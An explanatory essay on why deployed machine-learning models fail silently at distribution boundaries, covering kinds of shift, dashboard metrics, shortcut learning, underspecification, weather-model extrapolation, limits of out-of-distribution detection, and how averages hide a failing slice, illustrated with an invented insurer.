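# Why AI systems fail at distribution boundaries while monitoring dashboards stay green

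## Deployed models, distribution boundaries and monitoring dashboards

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past examples and applies to new cases. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read X-rays, and the language models behind chatbots work the same way. Once a model is in live use, or "deployed" or "in production" as engineers say, its operators usually watch it through a dashboard, which is a screen of charts and numbers. Many of these numbers have a threshold that sets off an alarm, and the dashboard is green when all of them are within their thresholds.

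A model can give wrong answers while its dashboard stays green. Models tend to do worse on cases unlike the ones they learned from. A model's distribution boundary is the region, rarely a sharp line, where new cases or their correct answers stop resembling the training examples. A typical dashboard can miss the resulting errors because its numbers often measure something other than correctness, or average correctness over so many ordinary cases that the errors barely change the result.

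### What a test score covers

Training starts from pairs. Each pair has an input x, such as a claim form or an X-ray, and a label y, the correct answer for that input. The distribution of the data, P(X,Y), is how often each kind of input occurs together with each correct answer. The training program adjusts the model f until its average error over the n training pairs is small:

(1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

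Here l is a loss function, which measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the right answer is y. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The developer wants to minimize the risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases the model will be used on, but nobody has those cases yet. So the developer keeps some past examples out of training, runs the finished model on them and reports the share it gets right.

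That share predicts live performance well as long as the live cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A model sometimes handles other cases too, but the score is no reason to expect it. Classical learning theory assumes that the two distributions are equal, which is rarely true in practice, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026).

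The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, mostly by differences in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. Its score would have been accurate, but only for telling sick older men from healthy students. In another of the textbook's cases, a company added images from a game engine to the training data for a roadside detector. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed inside a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture.

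Testing more before release has limits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Many AI systems also produce different outputs when run again on the same input.

### Kinds of distribution shift

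Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Engineers who follow it over time often say "drift". The usual classification comes from splitting P(X,Y) into two factors, which one can do in either direction:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. P(Y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(X|Y) is how often each input occurs among cases with a given correct answer. Four kinds of shift matter here.

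- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. A classifier that learned from photographs of cats and dogs now has to label cartoons of them.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. The usual name for a soft drink differs from one part of the United States to another.
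- Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups that make up P(X,Y). A hospital opens a children's ward, and an X-ray model that has seen mostly adults starts to receive more children.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the last of these. The training data are a mixture Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution within group g and α_g is that group's share. The live data are Σ β_g P_g, with the same groups in different shares. A model can perform well overall and still do badly on a rare group. In one collection of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues use, the smallest group supplies 0.2% of the 338,134 training images and the largest 88.5%.

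These kinds of shift overlap. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes treat changes over subgroups or over time as mostly a separate dimension from the other three, which seems right. When the mix of groups changes, P(X) changes too if the groups' inputs differ. P(Y|X) also changes if the groups have different correct answers for the same input and nothing in the input identifies the group.

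The classification is hardest to apply when a group never appeared in training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the ordinary definitions of a change in P(Y|X) are ill-defined when the two datasets do not cover the same inputs. An input that never occurred before has no old answer to compare with the new one. The standard fix for covariate shift also fails here. It retrains the model, weighting each training example by p(x)/q(x), the example's frequency in live use divided by its frequency in training. Where q(x) is zero, the weight is infinite and there is no example to apply it to.

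For monitoring, the important difference between shifts is whether they change the inputs, as a move from photographs to cartoons does. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example of a shift that doesn't, in which the pictures of animals stay the same but every "cat" is now called a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". The model's outputs don't change either, so a previously perfect classifier is now wrong every time, and only fresh labels could reveal the failure.

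### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 100,000 claims a month into those to pay, those to refuse and those to send to a human adjuster. The model gets 90% of them right. The company then launches a new type of policy, which grows from 0.1% of claims to 1%. The model gets only 40% of these claims right. Wrong decisions on the new policy rise from 60 a month to 600, while overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

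This is subpopulation shift, involving a group that was absent or nearly absent from the training data. It may also be concept shift. If the new policy covers a kind of water damage that the old ones exclude, and the claim form does not record which policy the customer holds, two identical forms can require opposite decisions.

### Three layers of a dashboard

Dashboard metrics fall roughly into three layers: service health, statistics of the model's inputs and outputs, and the correctness of outcomes.

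Service health is the oldest of these, and it comes from ordinary software. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's guidance for the engineers who run its services, recommends tracking four signals: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the system is). Uptime is another measure of service health. These measures reveal crashes, overload and broken connections, usually within minutes.

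Monitoring dashboards that track failure codes and latency do not reveal a wrong decision that arrives on time. When an insurer's model refuses a valid claim in a tenth of a second, the server returns the decision with HTTP code 200, the web's code for success. The request counts as a success and may improve the average latency. Google's definition of an error includes a code 200 with the wrong content, but tools that count failure codes cannot catch such a response. Catching it requires an end-to-end test, which sends a request and checks the content of the response, and somebody has to know beforehand what the right content is.

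Paul and Nandy, in slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describe a system in which a search component finds documents and a language model writes answers from them. Someone rebuilt the search index, which changed how the system scored the similarity of documents, and the language model began receiving many irrelevant ones. The system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for 11 days, and every component passed its health checks throughout. The language model was receiving unfamiliar input because of a change inside the system, not because customers had done anything new.

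Service health can occasionally point to a deeper problem. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One practitioner had traced a drop in a model's throughput to an input field that was arriving empty from another system. Teams in only three of the seven sessions recorded service health for their models. That is surprisingly few for the most basic layer of monitoring, possibly because a separate infrastructure team watches it.

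Input and output statistics are more popular. Teams in five of the sessions tracked inputs at the moment of prediction, measuring the share of missing values, the minimum and maximum, and how far the distribution had moved from a reference period. Teams in six sessions tracked predictions, which Leest and colleagues describe as the main catch-all indicator. One team expected about 5% of its cases to come out positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model.

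Statistics of this kind are good at exposing corrupted data and large changes in the population, and they are available at once because they need no labels. They cannot establish whether the answers are wrong. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, that a change in the distribution of predictions does not by itself establish that accuracy has fallen. The practitioners in the focus groups detected shifts easily but struggled to tell faults from holidays and sales campaigns. If anyone at the insurer had charted claims by policy type, the chart would have shown the new policy's tenfold growth, which would have looked like strong sales.

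Outcome correctness, the layer that bears directly on the question, compares decisions with what turned out to be true, or at least with a business result such as prevented losses. Four of the seven sessions tracked outcomes, and three computed accuracy where they had the feedback. The obstacles were practical. Outcomes came late, the model's own decision prevented them, or too much else had changed to attribute a movement in the business figures to the model. The insurer would also see the 40% only if it broke accuracy down by policy type. An aggregate figure for all claims would still be close to 90%.

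Seven sessions at six organisations are too few to show how common each layer is in industry, and Leest and colleagues class four of the seven as being at an early stage of monitoring. The literature suggests a similar pattern, though. Naveed and colleagues found that their 94 sources most often describe monitoring operational performance, changes in inputs, safety and changes in predictions. Only two mention concept shift. That count probably overstates the neglect, because the review counts predictive performance separately, and a team that checks accuracy against fresh labels would catch a concept shift without calling it one. The review also covers what authors and vendors write about (39 of the 94 sources are tool websites), which may differ from what operators do.

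### Silent failures

A silent failure triggers no alarm and comes to light through harm, complaint or audit. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines the measurement problem behind it. Let M be a measurement or set of measurements, and let D_ok be the distribution of values that M takes when the system is healthy. Evaluation blindness occurs when the system is in a failing state s, M(s) is indistinguishable from D_ok within some tolerance, and no other signal flags the discrepancy.

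The definition separates two kinds of failure. A failure is unmonitored if no current measurement detects it, but operators could compute one from the available signals that would. Bajaj calls this incidental blindness. A failure is undetectable if no function of the available signals would detect it, which Bajaj calls structural blindness. Catching the first kind requires a monitor that somebody already knows how to build. Bajaj's example is a filter for personal data in a model's outputs that nobody had configured. Catching the second kind requires a new source of information, such as people who judge a sample of answers.

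The line between an unmonitored failure and an undetectable one depends on which data one counts as available. Bajaj's main example of a structural case is a programming error in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, which corrupted the training calculations while the usual curves looked healthy. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists auditing the relevant quantity as a way to detect the error, and an engineer could have logged that quantity. The insurer example is ambiguous in the same way. If the insurer's appeals department already records which decisions on the new policy it overturned, the failure is unmonitored. If no one re-examines decisions and the claim form does not show the policy type, the failure is undetectable until the insurer collects new data.

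Bajaj also examined 36 incidents from public sources, such as court documents, regulatory filings, company post-mortems and press reports, and found that 19 (53%) were silent. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but two of the four cases of model drift, eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures and all five failures of evaluation systems were. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for evaluation failures.

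The 53% figure is uncertain. Even a random sample of 36 incidents would leave a range of roughly 37% to 68%, and this sample is not random. One author, Bajaj, created the taxonomy and assigned the labels. A second rater agreed with Bajaj on the failure class of all 20 incidents checked, but that check did not cover the "silent" labels. The five evaluation failures are silent by definition, and excluding them lowers the figure to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj's abstract describes 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of those are synthetic composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised company experience. The 36 exclude these composites. Bajaj treats the similar share across all 50 (52%) as a sign of robustness, but the composites provide little confirmation because Bajaj both composed and labelled them.

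This collection also uses the term "AI" loosely. One case is Horizon, a UK Post Office accounting system dating from 1999, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Another is a New York lawyer who filed a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had made up. There was no dashboard in that case, and the "measurement" that failed was the lawyer's own reading.

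The selection probably biases the silent share in both directions. Public records underrepresent failures that monitoring caught, because a brief outage that sets off an alarm and ends within the hour seldom reaches a court or a regulator. This raises the silent share. Failures that nobody has found are all silent, and leaving them out of the count lowers it.

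## Why models fail outside their training data and give no warning

The insurer's model does badly on the new policy even though no part of the model has broken. It applies the same function to every claim, and training fitted that function almost entirely to the old claims. Its output on other claims depends on which features it relies on, on accidents of the training run, and on the function's shape where it had no training data. Researchers study these causes as shortcut learning, underspecification and extrapolation, respectively. The causes overlap, and a single failure can involve all three.

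### Shortcut learning

Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label in the training data, even if the feature is unrelated to why the label is correct. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

The usual demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so a rule that checks only for water classifies 95% of them correctly. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained an ordinary classifier on these images and got the following results.

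| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often over land and over water, and the model's overall accuracy was 85.8%. Weighting the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set raises that figure to about 97%. An operator whose images continued to arrive in the training set's proportions would see about 97% accuracy, even though the model got 43% of waterbirds over land wrong.

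Training may not correct this, because a large network can eliminate its errors on the 56 waterbirds over land by memorising those images. Kumar blurred every training image and checked whether the model's answer changed. It changed for about 70% of the images with an unusual background, compared with 7.3% of landbirds over land and 3.5% of waterbirds over water. This fits the idea that the network classifies most images with one shared rule and memorises the exceptions individually. Memorising them lowers the training error but doesn't help the network classify new images of waterbirds over land. Kumar reports a single training run on a single dataset, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

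Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a medical example of a shortcut, a pneumonia detector that relied on markers in the X-rays. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the markers were a good predictor of the disease. Delzer and Bender attribute this to simplicity bias, which means that when several features predict the label, networks tend to rely on one that is easy to fit, such as a background texture or a watermark. Held-out images usually contain the same shortcut, as they did for the roadside detector and its game-engine texture.

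Developers can improve accuracy on groups they know about by rebalancing the training data. When Kumar made all four groups appear equally often in training, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 57.3% to 85.8%. Groups that nobody has identified are harder to protect. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that training for the worst case among known groups gives no direct control over a group left off the list. They show that every population has at least one group, though not necessarily every group, whose omission either leaves the method no better than ordinary training by its own standard or allows it to do worse on that group than ordinary training. The insurer's new policy could be such a group until somebody starts recording policy types.

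### Underspecification

Waterbirds at least contains 240 images that count against the shortcut. Sometimes the data contain none. Suppose two columns in the insurer's records, x₁ and x₂, have always been equal, and the correct answer is x₁. Then every function of the form

f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

makes no errors in training or on held-out cases, whatever the value of a. When a claim arrives with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is a, and the data do nothing to fix a. Its value depends on details such as the random numbers with which training started.

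D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the usual test images, but their accuracy varied much more once the researchers pixelated the images or changed the contrast. Classifiers for an eye disease also had matching test scores but performed differently on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

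When operators retrain a model on a schedule, each retraining may in effect draw a new value of a, so a new version can match its predecessor's test score exactly and still behave differently at the boundary. A test on cases where x₁ and x₂ differ would reveal the change, but only if someone thinks to include those cases.

### Extrapolation

Even a model with the right features has to output something where it has no data, and what it outputs depends on the type of function it uses. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² and the training examples cover x from 0 to 10. A decision tree and a neural network can both be almost perfect in that range and still be wrong at x = 20, where the right answer is 400. The tree splits the inputs into regions and predicts the average label in each, so it puts 20 in its outermost region and outputs just under 100. A network with the common ReLU units computes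 a function made of straight segments, so beyond the data it eventually continues in a straight line. If that line keeps the curve's slope at x = 10, the network outputs 300.

Weather forecasting allows an unusually clean test of how models perform outside their training data, because researchers can delete a known kind of event from that data and compare the forecasts with what the atmosphere did. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI weather model trained on global data from 1979 to 2015. They deleted every moment when sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. Because it also removed a quarter of the data, they trained other copies of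 the model, as a control, on a set that had lost a random quarter but kept its strong storms.

They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The controls forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The copies trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals, although Category 5 starts at about 970. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted it would weaken. Yet they scored about as well as the controls on ordinary global weather and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones.

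Pressure alone did not determine where the models failed. The training data still included many storms below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics, but those storms have a different physical mechanism, and they did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Copies trained without such cyclones only in the western Pacific, or only in the North Atlantic, still forecast storms there to intensify, though less accurately than a model trained on the full data.

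StormGen, a system that generates rainstorms for flood planning, may be a partial exception. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), it trained without the most severe storms and still produced storms in that range. But its users specify the kind of storm they want, which is an easier task than forecasting how strong a particular storm will become. It also tends to make storms longer and wetter than those in the reference catalogue.

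### Records and the 2026 hurricane season

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on weather that really had no precedent, which is less artificial than deleting data. It covers the cases in 2020 in which a place broke its record since 1979 for the time of year: 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can count many times because neighbouring places break records together. Over the whole year, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, the main single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. On the record-breaking cases, HRES beat all the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken,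 as if their forecasts were capped near the highest value in training.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison is unfair. Training that minimises squared error produces a forecast of the average outcome. If 35 and 41 degrees are equally likely, the best such forecast is 38, which is 3 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 41. HRES is a single simulation, so it can forecast 41. They therefore compared AI models that produce a range of forecasts with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent, on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the better AI model's probabilities for heat records scored 24% better than the physics-based model's. Between 39% and 45% of the records lay above every forecast in the physics-based range, against 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI models.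 A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9–16%, so the gap on that measure came largely from a range that was too narrow. The AI models still led on the overall scores after the correction.

This considerably weakens the evidence for a cap, at least for heat. It does not affect the cyclone experiment, in which the control models had the same design and training objective and still forecast the storms. A heat record also needn't be far outside the training data. Wessel and colleagues define records separately for each place and calendar month, relative to the years 1979 to 2017. A model may have learned about comparable heat from other places, or from later years if its training data included them.

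Two AI weather models seem to have forecast the heavy rain behind the Dubai flood of April 2024 by learning from storms in other regions. Rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, but the training data of the three AI models studied contained nothing above 33 mm for the area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, while FuXi stayed below 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute the two successes to similar storms, as heavy or heavier, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. Retraining the models without those other storms would have been the decisive test, but it was too expensive.

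Google DeepMind's model did well in the 2026 hurricane season, which might look like evidence against the claim that models fail outside their training data. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by September 6 the model was beating the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. In October, it placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

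But a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Even the FourCastNet copies trained without strong cyclones forecast tracks about as well as the full model. They failed on intensity, where Local 10 rates DeepMind's model as only level with the official forecasts. DeepMind had also worked to include strong storms in the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes training on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones alongside global weather data, and retraining each year. For 2023 and 2024, the model's average track error at five days was 230 km, against 370 km for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Its three-day intensity forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026)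 tested a related DeepMind model, apparently trained without the cyclone database. It forecast tracks better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds.

So the season is good evidence that AI can forecast hurricanes. It says little about storms stronger than any on record.

### What unlabelled data leave open

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave the best-known limit on how badly a model can do in a new setting, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Call the training setting S and the new one T, and let H be the family of functions from which training selects. In the case of two possible labels, every function h in H satisfies

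ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The left side, ε_T(h), is the error rate in the new setting, which the operator wants to know. The first term on the right is the error rate in the old setting, which a held-out test measures.

The second term measures how different the inputs are, but only in ways that matter to functions in H. Any two functions in H disagree on some fraction of inputs in S and some fraction in T. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of functions, is ½ d(S,T). In Waterbirds, a rule that checks the background and a rule that checks the bird disagree on 5% of the training images and 50% of the test images, so the term is at least 45 percentage points. The background rule's training error is 5%. If a perfect bird rule exists, the bound is therefore at least 50%, and the background rule's actual test error is 50%.

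Nobody needs labels to estimate d, only a pile of inputs from each setting. The last term is different:

λ = the smallest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) for any h′ in H

λ is the combined error of the single function in H that does best across both settings. It is small when one function could serve both, and large when the right answers conflict or H has no function good enough for both. Computing λ requires correct answers from the new setting.

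In the earlier example, where every "cat" becomes a "dog", the inputs have not changed, so d is zero, and the old error is also zero. Any function labels each picture correctly under exactly one of the two naming schemes, so its error rates under the two schemes add up to 100% and λ = 1. The bound therefore permits an error rate of 100%, which is the actual rate. Without new labels, the operator can compute only the two terms that are zero, so methods that estimate live accuracy without labels have to assume something about λ or an equivalent quantity.

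The inequality gives an upper limit, so a large right-hand side doesn't prove that a model is failing. For large neural networks, the number it gives is often useless, because such a flexible family of functions nearly always contains two that agree on the old inputs and disagree on the new ones. The inequality is mainly useful for showing what can and cannot be established from unlabelled data.

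### Why confidence can stay high

Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer, and a drop in confidence would be a natural warning. The last step of the model converts a score z for each of its K classes into a probability, using the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

A softmax classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the classes it knows, leaving nothing for "none of these". With two classes, scores of 4 and 0 give 98.2% confidence, and scores of 8 and 0 give 99.97%. In a ReLU network, scores tend to grow as an input moves away from the training data, because the network's output is made of linear pieces that keep rising or falling. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, moving far enough in almost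 any direction drives the confidence in some class towards 100%. Real inputs lie at finite distances, and networks are often less confident on unfamiliar ones, but they have no built-in tendency to be.

Calibration is the usual remedy. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels. Developers often calibrate a model by dividing all its scores by one number, chosen on held-out data to correct the average overconfidence on familiar cases. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that good calibration on familiar data generally did not carry over to shifted data, and that calibration worsened as the shift grew. But it can carry over, as in the tests by Wessel and colleagues, where the better AI model's forecast probabilities for heat records added up to nearly the right number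 of records, whereas the physics-based ensemble forecast far too few.

Another safeguard is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but this failed in the cyclone experiment. Underspecification gives some reason to expect it to work, since models with equal test scores may differ at the boundary. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran five copies of the model that had never trained on a strong tropical cyclone, each from 51 slightly different starting conditions. All 255 forecasts had the storm weakening at first, and none went below 980 hectopascals in five days. They wrote that the model was "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Disagreement also can't reveal errors that all the models share, and Zhang and colleagues found that different AI weather models tended to make errors on the same records, possibly because they had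 learned from the same data.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

An operator could instead run a separate detector for inputs from outside the training distribution, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Most such detectors use either the classifier's uncertainty or the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity measures whether an input is OOD. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs can be uncertain about an ambiguous picture of a cat, even though cats were in its training data. It can also represent an airplane much as it represents a dog, if the airplane happens to have the features that the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats.

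Detectors that measure how far an input is from the training data can also fail. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. A standard distance measure scored an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. With larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding those features required the unfamiliar images themselves, and an operator does not know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. The best features for one set of images also made detection worse on others.

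Researchers have also proved that no detection method can work in general. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when a method trained only on familiar examples can come close to the best possible detector. No method can guarantee this in general if familiar and OOD inputs can overlap. Even without overlap it can be impossible, because many different boundaries fit the familiar examples equally well. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) includes a case without overlap in which detection is learnable only under a condition that is hard for a real model to meet. The family of candidate rules must contain every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything.

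Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and OOD inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. But if some minimum distance separates the two, a method exists that can get arbitrarily close to correct with enough examples. There is no upper limit on how many it may need, unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size. They suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have properties like these. The insurer's claims may not, since two identical forms have zero distance between them even when they fall under different policies.

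Adjusting a detector as live data come in also has a limit. Suppose the detector flags the strangest-looking 5% of familiar inputs, and one month the flagged share rises to 14.5%. Familiar inputs may have drifted harmlessly, or 10% of the traffic may now be foreign and look just like the familiar inputs it already flagged. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the unlabelled scores can be identical in both situations, in which case no rule for setting the threshold from those scores can tell them apart. A threshold that holds false alarms at 5% in the harmless situation catches only about a third of the foreign inputs in the other.

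Detectors can still easily catch a corrupted file or a photograph in place of a claim form. The proofs rule out a general guarantee, and the hard cases are inputs that resemble familiar ones.

### Does scale remove the problem?

Many people in the field would reply that most of this evidence comes from small models with narrow training data, and that a model trained on a large part of the internet has far fewer cases left outside its training data. This objection has some merit. Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that, across many image models and several kinds of shift, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on shifted data. The pattern holds for average accuracy, but a later method called OODSelect finds subsets of the shifted data where it reverses.

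The most striking recent evidence for scale comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the test appeared in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game and that leading AI models scored below 1%. The March figure was not a lasting limit, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

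The 100% came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Both are large improvements, but a gap of nearly 30 points between setups should worry an operator, whose own setup will match neither. The scores also don't establish whether the model can now work out unfamiliar rules in general or whether its training included enough similar games. Researchers can separate those explanations for weather models by deleting data and retraining, but this is impractical for almost everyone with the largest language models.

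Controlled studies with small language models support the less flattering explanation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch on letter-shifting puzzles with the steps written out. The models were right essentially every time on combinations of operations from their training data and almost never on new combinations. Some wrong answers came with sensible-looking steps. A little extra training on the new combinations fixed the failures. The results show that fluent reasoning on familiar problems is weak evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar ones. Because these models learned only letter puzzles, the results don't establish where the boundary lies for a model like Astra.

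Much larger models also still relied on shortcuts in 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 image questions with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in a picture where the sun is plainly out. OpenAI's o3 got 29% of them right, against 85% of ordinary questions. Part of that gap arises because the researchers started from mistakes by GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. On newly generated images with the same cues, o3 got 50%. All 15 models in the study are now old, and current ones may do much better, though Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) still found that the best models err on questions that people find easy. Training one small model on images with misleading cues raised its accuracy on cues not included in that training from 35% to 78%, but somewhat lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions.

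Scale and broader training seem to widen the range of inputs a model can handle, sometimes very quickly. DeepMind also did this by adding cyclones to the training data. But scale and broader training do much less to provide a warning when a model fails outside that range. Li and colleagues argue that enlarging the model and its data doesn't fix the basic fault of OOD detectors, because a classifier's training still does nothing to make it represent what lies outside its classes.

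Making a model larger or training it on more data also doesn't help when the right answer did not exist until after training ended. If the insurer's new policy covers a kind of damage that every earlier policy excluded, no number of old claims will show that. A large language model has an advantage here because someone can add the new policy's wording to its instructions, and it may then apply the rule correctly without retraining. This works only if the insurer knows which policy each claim falls under and someone realises that the model needs the new wording.

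## How averages hide a failing group

Checking a model's answers against the correct ones would reveal errors that its confidence does not. Suppose the insurer has experienced adjusters decide a sample of claims from scratch each month, and the dashboard shows how often the model agreed with them. That figure is still an average over all claims.

### The arithmetic of a small slice

A slice is a definable subset of cases, such as the claims on one type of policy. If every case belongs to exactly one of k slices, the accuracy over all cases is

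A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k

where w is a slice's share of the cases and a is the model's accuracy on it. The new policy supplies 1% of the insurer's claims. If the model handled those claims as well as the rest, A would be 90%. With 40% accuracy on the new policy, it is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 40% = 89.5%

So a 50-point drop in accuracy on the new policy's claims lowers overall accuracy by half a point. Even if the model got every one of those claims wrong, overall accuracy would be 89.1%, and an alarm set at 88% would not go off. The Waterbirds classifier's average accuracy hid its errors in the same way.

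Half a point is also hard to tell from chance. If the adjusters check 500 claims a month, the measured accuracy will typically vary by up to 2.6 points either way through luck in the sampling, and only about five of the 500 claims will be on the new policy. A standard formula gives the number of labelled claims needed in each of two periods to detect a change in accuracy from p₁ to p₂:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

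The two z values depend on how often the insurer will tolerate a mistake. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change, which gives values of 1.96 and 0.84 and a squared sum of 7.85. Detecting a drop from 90% to 89.5% then takes about 58,000 claims in each period, while detecting a drop from 90% to 40% within the slice takes 11. The formula is rough for samples that small, and the usual correction raises the number to about 17.

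Nearly all of the difference comes from the denominator, which is the square of the drop. The drop is 100 times as large within the slice, so the denominator is 10,000 times as large. A random sample would need about 1,700 claims to include 17 on the new policy, but if the adjusters can tell which claims are on that policy, they could pick them directly.

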